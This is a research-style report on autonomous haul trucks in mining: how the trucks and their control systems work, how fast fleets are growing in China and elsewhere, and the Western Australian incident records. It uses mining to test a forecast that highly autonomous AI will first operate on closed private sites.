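# Will Highly Autonomous AI Start on Private Industrial Sites? Evidence from Driverless Mining

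## What is a driverless mine, and what is being forecast from it?

In a driverless mine, usually an open pit, trucks with nobody at the wheel carry ore and waste rock from the digging face to a crusher or dump. The first commercial fleets began work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. In July 2026 the research firm GlobalData counted more than 5,600 surface-mine haul trucks that drove themselves or carried the equipment to do so later, a figure cited in *The physical AI divide* (Thompson, 2026). At Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, a fleet of 78 trucks converted to run without drivers has moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction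 Index, 2026).

In a driverless mine, the trucks drive themselves, but people still operate the excavators, water and level the roads, repair the trucks and supervise the fleet from a control room. Under ISO 17757, the international safety standard for these machines, a machine is in autonomous mode when it performs all its safety-critical and mining functions "without operator interaction", though a person may still tell it where to go. The NSW Resources Regulator adopted this definition in *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020).

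### How one load moves

An autonomous haulage system consists of the trucks, positioning equipment, radio network, control software and control room that together move ore without drivers. Designs differ between manufacturers. Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* (2018), for which a reporter watched the system at the company's Arizona test site, describes two programs. Dispatch tracks the machines, loading points and dumps, and assigns each truck its next job. FrontRunner guides the truck there. Dispatch is the older program, and mines were using it to assign jobs to trucks with human drivers well before the first driverless fleets.

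Once assigned a job, the truck determines its position using a satellite receiver, supplemented by gyroscopes, radar and lasers. It compares that position with a route on a digital map of the pit, which staff must update as digging changes the ground.

Driverless trucks share the mine's roads, so the control system has to keep them apart. Hamada and Saito's *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization* describes how Hitachi's system does this with a technique from the railways. The system divides each route into sections and allows only one truck on a section at a time. As a truck nears the end of its section, it requests the next one. If that section is free, the control system grants the request and the truck drives on. If another truck holds the section, for instance where two roads merge, the approaching truck waits. Screens in nearby vehicles show the reserved stretch as a line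 ahead of the truck, called the permission line.

The railway method also uses less radio capacity, a resource that limits how many trucks a mine can run. A truck needs no contact with the control system while it is inside its own section, so it does not have to report its position many times a minute. Hamada and Saito estimated that the same network could support about 1.7 times as many vehicles this way as with continuous tracking.

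At the face, a human excavator operator marks the spot where the truck should stand. The system generates a path to it, and the truck positions itself under the bucket. Once loaded, the truck receives a route to the crusher or the dump, tips its load there and becomes available for the next job.

A fallen rock or a vehicle unknown to the control system may still block a reserved road, so the trucks carry their own detection equipment, chiefly radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Caterpillar describes lidar as the core of its trucks' perception system. Komatsu's trucks stop when they detect an obstacle, and a separate function draws a "safety envelope" around every machine and warns when two envelopes cross. Mine staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that detection works poorly when a truck is reversing. The equipment also does not replace a driver's feel for the road.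 The control room has no direct view of the surface, so it depends on people in the pit to report that a ramp is wet and the trucks should slow down.

Two people staff the control room in the Komatsu arrangement. A manager at the company's software subsidiary said a good operator can handle up to 30 trucks once the digging and dumping points are in the system. An Australian controller whom Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote gave an average of 25. Controllers release new roads for use, deal with stoppages and sometimes direct a truck themselves. The map that the trucks follow has to match the road that human drivers nearby see. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a case in which a controller sent a truck around a turning loop to reach an excavator. The loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground, and the truck collided with a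 water cart whose driver did not know the truck was about to turn.

### Losing contact

All of this depends on a radio network, usually Wi-Fi or LTE, the standard behind 4G mobile phones. A truck that loses the network is supposed to stop. In Hitachi's design, the truck can first finish the section it already has permission to use, but it needs new permission to go further.

Stopping is the safe response for traffic, but it can be dangerous for a person on foot because a stationary truck may be in either of two states. A truck in exception mode has stopped by itself and may move again without an order once the cause clears. A suspended truck stays where it is even after the cause clears, and people may approach it. From the ground, the two look much alike except for indicator lights that show the mode.

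WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) shows how easily people confuse them. After a communications trailer failed, two trucks stopped, and two workers went to drive them away by hand. The trucks were still connected, though everyone assumed they had lost contact. Staffed vehicles nearby had dropped off the network, and the control system had kept a protective bubble around those vehicles, which held the trucks in exception mode. When somebody deactivated the last of the vehicles, the bubble vanished, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove on with their previous instructions while the workers were trying to board. Neither worker was hurt. Each component had worked as designed, but the workers had misunderstood the trucks.

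### The autonomous zone and the people in it

Driverless trucks run only inside an autonomous zone, a part of the mine where the operator restricts entry with signs, barricades and training requirements. A vehicle without the right equipment needs an escort. A weekly incident bulletin from the Government of British Columbia (2023) describes a loader operator who was waiting for a guide but instead followed a supervisor's vehicle into the zone. The supervisor heard the loader and led it out.

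People also drive other vehicles in the zone. Water carts spray the roads to keep dust down, graders level them, dozers push rock about at the loading and dumping areas, and light vehicles bring supervisors, surveyors and mechanics. When Hamada and Saito calculated how many vehicles a network could handle, they assumed two and a half driver-operated vehicles for every dump truck. Mines will vary, but this assumption gives an idea of how much human traffic the designers expected.

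Nobody can specify in advance where a grader or a supervisor will need to go, so staffed vehicles carry a site awareness system instead of getting reserved sections. The system broadcasts the vehicle's position and displays the driverless trucks' planned paths. In Hitachi's version, the control system projects a buffer area in front of each staffed vehicle. If the buffer overlaps a section that a truck holds, the driver sees a warning and the truck receives an instruction to slow or stop.

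Safety therefore depends heavily on the human driver reading a screen correctly while driving. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, cite a near miss in which the screen sat between the front seats, outside the driver's field of view. Manufacturers also provide cruder protections. Komatsu puts a button in the control room and in every vehicle to stop all the driverless trucks at once, and Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line* describes a portable stop device for each person who enters the zone.

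### Fixed rules and machine learning

Most of a driverless haul truck's behaviour follows rules that engineers wrote. Only one truck may occupy a section at a time, intersections have an order of priority that Caterpillar calls "predetermined", and a truck stops if it meets an obstacle or loses its connection. *Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems*, a literature review by Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues (2026), lists "deterministic truck behavior" among the changes that these systems bring to a mine, meaning that the same inputs produce the same action. Komatsu's staff told Equipment World that they were trying to turn the operation "into almost a conveyor belt".

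Machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of written rules, has a smaller role. Chimbwanda and colleagues point to its use in routing, traffic management and dispatch. They say researchers are increasingly exploring reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for haul cycles, which suggests that this use is more experimental than established. Machine learning is probably also used to interpret camera images, since machine vision generally relies on learned models.

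A driverless haul truck can work through a shift without a person approving each movement, and in that respect it is highly autonomous. But it makes very few decisions of its own, which matters for any comparison with AI. In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum reserves the word "automatic" for processes in which a machine follows well-defined rules, and much of driverless haulage would fit that description.

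### Drills, loaders and dozers

Haul trucks are the best-known autonomous machines in mining, but not the only ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce a count of 183 installations of autonomous or semi-autonomous fleets publicly reported up to 2022, 44% of them in Australia. Surface trucks and underground loaders were the most common, followed by drills.

Automation has gone furthest in surface drills. An Australian mine drilled the first fully automated production bench in 2014, and by 2021 the mining company Rio Tinto was operating 26 autonomous drills. In some control rooms, one workstation is used to supervise three rigs.

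Underground loaders, which scoop up broken rock and carry it to a tipping point, are mostly semi-autonomous. An operator in a control room fills the bucket remotely, because that is the difficult part, then switches the loader to drive to the dump, tip and return by itself. More than 50 mines have installed such loaders since 2006. Crews at NorthParkes, an Australian mine, found that one person could manage four loaders but settled on three because four was too tiring. Mines currently keep all people and other equipment out of the area where these loaders run, which is much stricter than in an open pit, where the zone is shared.

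Semi-autonomous dozers operate at only a small number of sites. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that the operator performs the first push in a strip of ground remotely, and the dozer then repeats the job for up to 12 passes before the operator has to reconnect. One person may supervise four dozers. Excavators have little automation beyond driver aids, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick saw no prospect of automated excavators soon. The Syama gold mine in Mali, where drills, loaders and trucks are all autonomous, is perhaps the most fully automated underground mine, and it remains unusual. Mines have largely automated travel and repetitive tasks, while people still do most of the digging, where the material differs with every bucket.

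### The forecast

People draw a narrow prediction and a broad one from this record. The narrow one is that self-driving vehicles may become ordinary in mines before they do on public roads. Nordqvist (2026) argues this in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, and points to the Chinese company CiDi, which has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines. The broad prediction is that highly autonomous AI systems in general will start work on private industrial sites, where the public does not go and outsiders see little.

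The broad form of the forecast is too vague to be wrong, because nearly every technology runs somewhere private before it runs in public, if only in its builders' workshop. A testable version is that most kinds of highly autonomous AI will first operate on a closed site, at least six months before comparable operation in public, and that during that interval outsiders will learn about the systems mainly from their operators' reports.

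In this report, a system is highly autonomous if it carries out a work task for hours or longer and chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Highly autonomous AI is a system of this kind whose choices come largely from machine learning. Today's driverless haul trucks are a precedent for the forecast, but most of them do not meet this definition of highly autonomous AI. Remotely driven machines do not meet it either.

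A closed site is a workplace whose owner controls who and what may enter, such as a mine, a port terminal, a factory or an AI company's own computer systems. Using software that outsiders can also obtain and test counts as public operation, even if a customer runs it on a closed site. An AI company's internal use of an unreleased model counts as closed.

First operation means the start of routine productive work that lasts at least three months. This excludes trials, demonstrations and trucks that only have the equipment fitted, although the GlobalData figure includes such trucks. The three-month and six-month thresholds are judgement calls. They are meant to exclude the brief head start that any developer has over its customers, and to require a lead long enough for failures to accumulate unseen.

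Public scrutiny is the ability of people outside the operating company, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, to find out how a system works and fails without depending on the company's goodwill. It comes in degrees, and even closed sites can be subject to some. Western Australia requires a company to submit a project management plan before it introduces autonomous machines, and New South Wales requires mines to notify the regulator when an autonomous heavy machine goes out of control. A robotaxi's software remains secret even though anyone can see the car on a city street. The forecast could therefore be right about where AI starts but wrong about scrutiny, if AI starts on closed sites that are closely inspected.

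A series of dated cases across different kinds of system would support the forecast if closed sites came first by the required margin and outsiders learned of early failures late or only through the operator. The forecast would fail if the main kinds of highly autonomous AI started in public, or if companies released them to customers at about the time they began relying on them internally. It would also fail if a person at closed sites still had to approve every consequential step, because those systems would not be highly autonomous.

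Driverless mining can support such a forecast only as a member of a reference class, a set of comparable past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is. To judge whether a new technology will begin on closed sites, one counts how often earlier ones did. The mining industry counts as one case despite its thousands of trucks, because they come from a small group of manufacturers, do the same job and are subject to similar economics. If someone starts by treating every rate at which autonomous technologies begin on closed sites, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, one confirming case raises their estimate from one half to two thirds. This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s confirmations in n cases. The central 90% of the updated probability still runs from about 22% to 97%. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because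 mining was chosen for fitting the pattern. A fair count has to include technologies chosen without regard to where they started, and its result will depend on whether a software agent is best compared to a 300-ton truck, a factory robot or another piece of software.

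## How fast have driverless trucks spread?

After the first commercial fleets of 2008, driverless haul trucks spread slowly for about twelve years and then very quickly. Caterpillar entered the market in 2013 with six trucks and had more than 150 by 2018. Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022) reports over 550 by September 2022. Yet driverless machines still seem to have been rare on mine sites after more than a decade of commercial use. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) estimates that driverless and remotely controlled machines together made up less than 1% of the world's main mining machines in 2020.

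The longest series of worldwide counts comes from GlobalData, which tracks trucks mine by mine and sells the results. Mining Technology, a trade site, published the totals for 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and S&P Global (2023) published the total for 2023. The latest total is in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The last column is the world total minus China's.

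| Date of count | World | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 769 | no figure | no figure |
| May 2022 | 1,068 | 69 | 999 |
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | no figure | no figure |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The total grew by about 47% a year over the five years, enough to double it in under two years. At least 63% of the trucks in the latest count were added after July 2024. Most driverless trucks therefore have a short working record, and long-run evidence about accidents has to come from a minority of trucks, many of them in Australia.

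### Delivered, ready or running

Articles that quote GlobalData's totals often describe all the trucks as operating, although some are only "autonomous-ready" and may still have a driver.

Suppliers in China had shipped nearly 8,500 driverless systems for mine trucks by the end of June 2026, and nearly 6,000 of them were running, according to *矿山生产向绿向智转型 无人驾驶矿卡海内外订单纷至沓来* (2026), on the website of the state broadcaster CCTV. So around 30% of the shipped systems were not running. Most of those were probably on trucks that were awaiting commissioning or that mines had already withdrawn.

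The Chinese figure also suggests that GlobalData misses many trucks. Its July 2026 count for China is about a third lower than CCTV's count of running trucks, although GlobalData's wider definition should make it higher. A better estimate for the world in mid-2026 adds CCTV's 6,000 trucks in China to GlobalData's 1,841 elsewhere. This gives roughly 7,800 running trucks, minus any outside China that were ready but not running.

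The Chinese total is roughly consistent with figures for the largest supplier, EACON, which runs fleets for mine owners. EACON had 2,580 active trucks at the end of 2025, according to Tiger Brokers' *Leading Autonomous Mining Vehicle Firm EACON Nears Hong Kong IPO*. Publicity for its stock market listing, in Kyodo News PR Wire's *World's First Autonomous Mining IPO Draws Top-Tier Cornerstone Lineup*, gave it 55.5% of the Chinese market by number of vehicles. Together these figures imply about 4,650 trucks nationwide. The China National Coal Association's annual report, as *China Energy News* (2026) summarised it in August, put the number in operation on the same date at more than 4,000. Both totals depend on what companies disclose.

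EACON's fleet grew from about 40 trucks in mid-2023 to 1,000 at the end of 2024, according to Caixin Global (2025). By the end of June 2026, it was running more than 3,100 trucks and had orders for over 1,000 more, according to *Economic Daily*'s *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (2026).

The same newspaper gives CiDi more than 1,900 trucks at that date, but this figure counts shipments. CiDi sells hardware and software to mines, which run the trucks themselves, so adding its figure to EACON's would mix trucks sold with trucks in operation. CiDi's deliveries rose from 28 in 2023 to 630 in 2025, according to the brokerage platform Futu. Futu also carried a company total of 1,500 trucks "delivered or in the process of" delivery. Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026) described a "fleet" of more than 1,700 in July.

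Komatsu (2026) counts all the driverless trucks it has commissioned since 2008 in the ultra-class (the very largest models), presumably including some that have since been retired. It commissioned the 1,000th at a gold mine in Nevada in April 2026. The Chinese manufacturer Tonly has agreed to supply 800 trucks to a customer in Xinjiang, but those are only on order. The mining magazine Skillings (2026) warns against adding such figures together.

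Counts of the same fleet can also differ. Pitts (2026) cites Rio Tinto's own published profile for a figure of more than 130 autonomous trucks in its iron ore mines, while GlobalData counted 305 for the company in July 2025. GlobalData's count for Australia fell from 975 trucks in May 2023 to 927 in July 2024. Either the analysts revised their method or some trucks left service.

### China and everywhere else

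The number of driverless trucks counted in China rose from 562 in July 2024 to 2,090 in July 2025. That rise made up 87% of the world's increase, while the fleet in all other countries combined grew by 15%. Over the following year, China accounted for 95% of the increase, and the fleet in the rest of the world grew by 6%. China's share of the trucks counted worldwide rose from 27% in July 2024 to 68% in July 2026.

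Some of the Chinese leap in 2024–25 is probably GlobalData counting trucks it had previously missed. According to the coal association, China's fleet roughly doubled every year and reached 4,000 trucks at the end of 2025. That implies about 1,400 trucks in mid-2024, two and a half times GlobalData's number. The fleet would then have doubled over the next twelve months, whereas GlobalData's figures show it nearly quadrupling. China's share of the world's increase hardly changes, at about 86% with the association's growth rate.

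The slowdown outside China may also be partly an artefact. Komatsu's total rose from just over 900 driverless trucks in October 2025 to 1,000 the following April, and its list of regions where the system operates does not include Asia. Komatsu alone therefore appears to have added nearly 100 trucks outside China in six months, while GlobalData found only 99 more there in a whole year. Both figures could be right if GlobalData had already listed many of those trucks as ready.

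Counting trucks also overstates China's share of capacity, because its trucks are smaller. The Tonly trucks bound for Xinjiang are in the 90-tonne class, while Komatsu's 1,000th driverless truck carries 290 tonnes. If those two were typical, China would have two-thirds of the world's driverless trucks but only about 40% of their carrying capacity. Fleets on both sides vary, so the 40% is a crude estimate, but China's share of capacity is clearly lower than its share of trucks.

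The case for removing drivers is stronger when trucks are small, because removing them saves more in wages per tonne. A pit needs three 90-tonne trucks, and three sets of drivers, to carry what one 290-tonne truck can. A big Chinese pit may need hundreds of trucks. The Baishihu coal mine in Xinjiang had 420 driverless trucks in July 2025, more than all of Canada had.

Chinese government policy also encourages automation in coal mines. In January, *China Energy News* (2026) reported that seven ministries and agencies had set a target for robots to take over at least 30% of dangerous and heavy jobs in coal mines by 2026. The current five-year plan for coal sets a target of 75% of production capacity in "intelligent" mines by 2030, up from just over 65% at the end of 2025. Neither target is specifically about driverless trucks, so it is hard to say how many trucks were deployed because of them,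 but open-pit coal mines had 87.7% of the driverless trucks running at the end of 2025.

The suppliers also differ. Caterpillar and Komatsu sold automation largely for their own trucks, and in July 2024 they still held 74% of the market that could be identified by brand, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024). Two years later Tonly and another Chinese manufacturer, LGMG, had overtaken both. Much of the software for Chinese fleets comes from specialists such as EACON, whose system works on new and existing trucks of more than 60 models. A mine can therefore buy cheaper trucks from one company and the driving system from another.

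Mines outside China also retrofit trucks, as the 78 converted trucks at Roy Hill show. China seems more distinctive in how its mines pay for automation. *China Energy News* describes the main business model as service contracts, in which the supplier stays on to keep the system working. Zhang (2026), a reporter for the news site Huanqiu, found that such services brought in half of EACON's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Under these contracts, a mine needs less expertise of its own, and perhaps less capital, than automation used to require.

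It may also mean that mines are not yet paying the full cost. EACON lost 390 million yuan in 2024 on revenue of 986 million. Young, who writes about Chinese listed companies, reports that stiff competition in China is eroding CiDi's margins. If some suppliers fail, prices could rise, which would slow adoption. But suppliers' costs may just as easily fall as fleets grow.

### What mines gain, and what holds them back

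A mine recovers the cost of automation mainly by getting more hours out of each truck and by paying fewer drivers. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2018 its autonomous trucks each worked about 700 hours more than its conventional ones, or 8% of a year, at a cost about 15% lower. Driverless trucks lose less time at shift changes and keep a steadier pace. Mining companies usually claim productivity gains of 10% to 30%, according to Robarts. But they are describing their own investments, and mines often rebuild their roads and radio networks when they automate, which would help trucks with drivers too.

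Reported productivity in China is more modest. A project manager at the Shengli East No. 2 coal mine in Inner Mongolia, which has 260 driverless trucks, told *Economic Daily* that the trucks there were about as efficient as trucks with drivers. EACON makes the same claim for its whole fleet and hopes eventually to reach 120% of human efficiency. Individual mines range from 98% at Huolinhe to 107% at a Tianchi Energy mine.

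At those levels the gain has to come largely from labour. Nearly half the workforce of a traditional open-pit mine works in haulage, according to Zhang, and Chinese mines have trouble recruiting drivers. CiDi's chief executive told Reuters that one person can monitor about 100 trucks, several times the 25 to 30 that controllers handle in the Australian and Komatsu operations. This figure comes from a supplier and excludes the people who maintain the roads and equipment.

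A mine has to weigh these savings against the large costs it must pay before the first driverless truck runs. The Bagdad copper mine in Arizona began converting its fleet in 2023. It built a command centre, upgraded its communications, widened roads and set up an isolated zone. By August 2025 all 33 autonomous trucks were working, with seven staffed trucks still in a separate area. A control room and a radio network cost about the same for 15 trucks as for 70, which is why the largest mines automated first.

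Caterpillar wrote in 2022 that early adopters had more than 70 trucks and that automation was becoming viable for fleets of fewer than 15. But Krishnan estimates that a 20-truck autonomous fleet can require more than $150 million upfront, or more than $7.5 million per truck. Retrofitting existing trucks lets mines start smaller. At the Norton gold mine in Western Australia, EACON converted six Komatsu trucks, which at first worked only the day shift. In China, according to *China Energy News*, small and medium-sized mines still invest too little because the payback takes too long.

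The trucks also need well-maintained roads and a reliable network. A driverless truck stops when it loses its connection, so a radio fault can halt production across part of the mine. Staff at Shengli East No. 2 acknowledged that their system works less well in extreme weather and on broken road surfaces, and that its communications and sensors are complicated to maintain. Their account is a reason for caution about suppliers' claims that the trucks work reliably in snow, fog and temperatures of minus 40°C.

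Many mines own trucks from several manufacturers, and a system built for one brand may not work on the others. Such a mine can replace trucks early, fit an independent system or automate only part of the fleet. Hitachi signed a memorandum with the American company Pronto in July 2026 to develop automation for several brands, but the two have not announced a joint product. China lacks common standards for communication between platforms, so a mine that chooses one supplier may struggle to connect another's machines later.

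Some underground mines gave up on automated equipment, and others needed several attempts to make it work. Pitts points to the obstacles underground, where tunnels change as mining proceeds, visibility is poor and machines have to share tight spaces. Fleet counts miss the failed attempts because they record the mines where automation succeeded. These failures also suggest that control over a site is not enough by itself, since the owner of an underground mine can exclude the public as completely as the owner of an open pit can and still be unable to run the machines profitably.

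### How large is the share?

Autonomous machines have spread quickly but are still a small share of the equipment in the world's mines. GlobalData estimated in November 2025 that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely controlled equipment made up 4.2% of the trucks, loaders and surface drills in mines. MINE (2026), a trade magazine, put the share at a little over 4% in May 2026, not counting remotely controlled machines.

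The share among haul trucks alone is higher where adoption has gone furthest. It is well over 10% in Australia and about 90% in Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in the west of the country, a figure Nordqvist takes from the company. Reuters puts China's share at roughly 10%, which looks high. Zhitong Finance's *Driverless driving in mining areas is an optimal commercial track* cites an estimate by the investment bank CITIC Construction Investment of nearly 100,000 mine trucks in China. The 6,000 driverless trucks running there would be about 6% of that total, and even all 8,500 shipped systems would be less than 9%.

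Driverless trucks rose from 1.1% of mine trucks sold in China in 2021 to 16.1% in 2025, according to Soochow Securities figures quoted by Tiger Brokers. Their share of trucks in use is lower because trucks stay in service for years, so sales alone greatly overstate how far driverless trucks have spread there.

Adoption is also uneven from site to site. Ten of the almost 300 mines in GlobalData's records, seven in China and three in Australia, held 30% of the autonomous and remotely controlled machines. Driverless haulage is routine at these ten mines, though still unusual at most others. A handful of sites can be enough to put AI use on private sites ahead of its use in public, long before the industry as a whole has changed.

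### How well did the forecasters do?

In June 2022, GlobalData forecast that the world would have more than 1,800 autonomous haul trucks by the end of 2025, as reported in MINE's *Australia continues to dominate the use of autonomous haul trucks*. The count passed 1,800 by July 2024 and was more than double that by July 2025. China accounted for nearly all of the gap between the forecast and the count. The rest of the world had 1,742 trucks, close to the forecast for the whole world. China had 69 trucks when the forecast was made, and the analysts expected growth to come from orders by the Australian company BHP and the Canadian oil sands.

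Even the established companies fell behind their plans. BHP intended to automate up to 500 trucks by 2023, but GlobalData found 360 in July 2025.

In 2025, GlobalData's next forecast was for close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030. This implied growth of about 5% a year from 3,832 trucks, although the count had grown 84% in the previous year. The count passed 5,000 within twelve months. The forecast seems to have rested partly on an outdated assumption, since it included Chinese coal miners reaching 500 trucks by 2027, while the same article gave China's existing fleet as 2,090. Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, still repeated the 5,000 figure in December 2026.

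Chinese forecasts, by contrast, have tended to be too high. In September 2025 Huatai Securities expected driverless trucks to exceed 30% of mine trucks by 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *It is estimated that by 2026, the proportion of intelligent coal mines* (2025). The share was between 6% and 10% in mid-2026, so this forecast will almost certainly prove wrong. If Huatai meant the share of new sales, that share would still have to double from its 2025 level.

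In the best-known Chinese forecast, Wang Danshi, an official of the coal association, predicted in January 2026 that the national fleet would pass 10,000 trucks in 2026–27. A second account of Wang's views that month was vaguer, saying that the fleet would move towards that scale over the next few years. It is too early to tell whether the forecast is right. Cumulative shipments should pass 10,000 by the end of 2026, but shipped trucks are not necessarily in operation. If the operating fleet keeps growing as it did in the first half of 2026, it will reach 10,000 at some point in 2027, and Wang's forecast would come true on this stricter measure too.

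Forecasters expect the boom to continue. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan expects driverless trucks to make up more than half of Chinese mine-truck sales and over 40% of the trucks in use by 2030. If China has 100,000 mine trucks in total, the driverless fleet would have to grow about 50% a year from mid-2026 to reach that share, well below the recent pace. In CFi's *＂六年暴涨近百倍＂！国产＂钢铁巨兽＂，迎来爆发期* (2026), Sun Zhidong, an analyst at an investment fund, makes the bolder prediction that annual shipments will pass 20,000 within two or three years. At that rate, suppliers could equip every mine truck in China in about five years. But Sun does not expect many smaller mines to adopt the technology until after 2028, so large mines would have to take most of the early shipments.

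## What has gone wrong with driverless mining machines?

Most of the detailed public accounts of accidents with driverless mining machines come from Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally and found such accounts only there. They also searched records of 91,957 American mine injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020. They found 76 that seemed to concern automation, but none involved an automated mining machine.

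Their main source was a Western Australian government database of short summaries of incidents that mines reported between January 2010 and May 2021. It contained 61 incidents involving automated machines, 53 of them involving haul trucks and 8 involving drill rigs. The truck incidents break down as follows.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A staffed vehicle crossed the truck's path | 18 (7 collisions) |
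| The truck lost traction | 10 |
| A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| A person was driving the truck | 3 |
| Every component worked as designed | 2 |
| A person switched the truck to manual by mistake | 1 |
| The truck reversed after a communications loss | 1 |
| A tyre smoked | 1 |
| Lightning struck the truck | 1 |
| The study gives no description | 6 |

In the most common type of incident, a water cart, grader, dozer or light vehicle crossed a truck's permission line, and the truck braked. Several of the drivers had checked their site awareness screens. In 2016 a water-cart driver saw an approaching truck on the screen, judged there was enough room to turn, and carried on. The truck's sensors had a poor view of the cart from that side. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two vehicles collided. On a night shift in 2019, another water-cart driver relied on the map display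 because a light tower was shining at the windscreen. The driver misread the truck's position and stopped three metres from it.

One near miss probably had a different cause. In January 2018 the driver of a light vehicle passed less than 10 metres in front of a turning truck and neither stopped nor reported it. The truck's recordings revealed the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver had seen the truck and relied too much on it to brake.

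Some of the 53 incidents had little to do with automation. In one, a lightning strike made a tyre explode and damaged the cab of a truck climbing a ramp. Haight and Burgess-Limerick prefer to count this as a serious accident that automation prevented, since a driver might have been in the cab.

Two of the eight drill-rig incidents involved smoke or fire. The other six happened while a rig was driving to a new position. Two rigs ran into a ridge of earth or a trough, three hit or nearly hit another rig, and one hit a parked light vehicle. The rigs move slowly, so a severe collision is unlikely, but obstacle detection evidently does not always work. The summaries rarely explain why it failed.

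A mine's own records show a different pattern of incidents because they include those too minor to be reported by law. Pascoe and colleagues, whose study Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, analysed the haul truck incidents that BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine recorded over the four years when driverless trucks were introduced. The machines that clean up around the excavator had the most incidents. The control system can switch a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, and trucks entering the work area surprised dozer operators who were not watching their screens.

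### Wrong maps and boundaries

In August 2014, a driverless truck and a water cart collided at an unmarked turning loop during a night shift at Jimblebar. The cart was coming the other way as the truck turned, and its driver tried to get clear. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

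WorkSafe WA criticised how the mine planned and assigned its roads. It also listed as a contributory cause that the cart's driver was not fully aware of the truck's path, which was shown on a screen in the cart. This seems a little hard on the driver, because without a sign at the junction the screen was the only warning, and nobody can watch a screen constantly while driving a water cart at night.

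An error in a digital boundary nearly caused a collision in May 2018. Staff at an open pit had incorrectly updated the area in which an autonomous drill rig could move. The rig drove past a line of cones, which a human operator would presumably have noticed, and into an area where people were working with a staffed drill. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away.

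At Jimblebar, people in light vehicles had to lock an active work area in the control system to keep the trucks out. When they forgot, or did not press the button properly, trucks drove in. Automation meant that truck drivers could no longer make mistakes, but the trucks now depended on somebody else entering the right information.

### Roads that the trucks cannot assess

Most of the ten losses of traction in the Western Australian database followed rain or heavy watering. In July 2017 an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. It braked and slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane. Then it crossed the edge of its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and slid into a ridge of earth at the roadside. This took nine seconds in all. An initial investigation found that somebody had overwatered the ramp and that the truck had "operated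 as designed". In May 2018 another truck slid from a wet patch onto a dry one, turned sideways and rolled over onto its cab.

The best-known case, again from Jimblebar, happened on 16 March 2019, when an empty driverless truck slid out of its lane in heavy rain and into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded truck at 27 km/h. Nobody was nearby. According to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, BHP told the regulator that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the rain came on so suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring the mine to put adequate controls in place while the investigation continued.

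The state had published a code of practice for autonomous mining four years earlier. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* notes that the code had no specific guidance on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather. Eleven months after the Jimblebar collision, a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain at a Western Australian pit, which the database does not name.

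Wet roads accounted for 27% of driverless truck incidents at Jimblebar. A driver who sees the rain get heavier can slow down and warn the others by radio, but a driverless fleet has only its traction controls until people lower the speed limits. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than trucks with drivers, though they think an alert and experienced driver would probably cope better.

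Braking can cause a slide. Trucks at Jimblebar stopped immediately when they lost the network, and this often carried them out of their lanes. Others slid after suddenly detecting an object. Their sensors could not distinguish tumbleweeds from vehicles, so the trucks braked hard for both. A truck that brakes hard on a wet ramp may end up in the oncoming lane.

Driverless trucks also miss obstacles they should stop for. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2023) reports that in May 2023, five driverless trucks drove over a fallen rock that their optical detection system had not picked up. Staff found the damage only after one truck developed a steering fault and someone reviewed the video. A driver would probably have felt the bump and reported the rock before four more trucks hit it.

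### When contact is lost and restored

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia backed into a parked one at low speed. According to press details that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite, the truck lost its Wi-Fi connection while reversing and stopped. When the connection came back, the truck detected the parked one behind it with its lidar and stayed where it was, but then reversed into it.

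Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the low-speed incident involving two of its driverless trucks "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". Burton (2019), in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, also reported that the regulator would review the company's internal investigation before deciding what to do next. Haight and Burgess-Limerick were unconvinced by Gaines's statement and thought some kind of communications error had clearly occurred. The regulator's one-sentence summary in the database gives no cause, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the truck moved because of a software fault, an instruction from the control room or something else.

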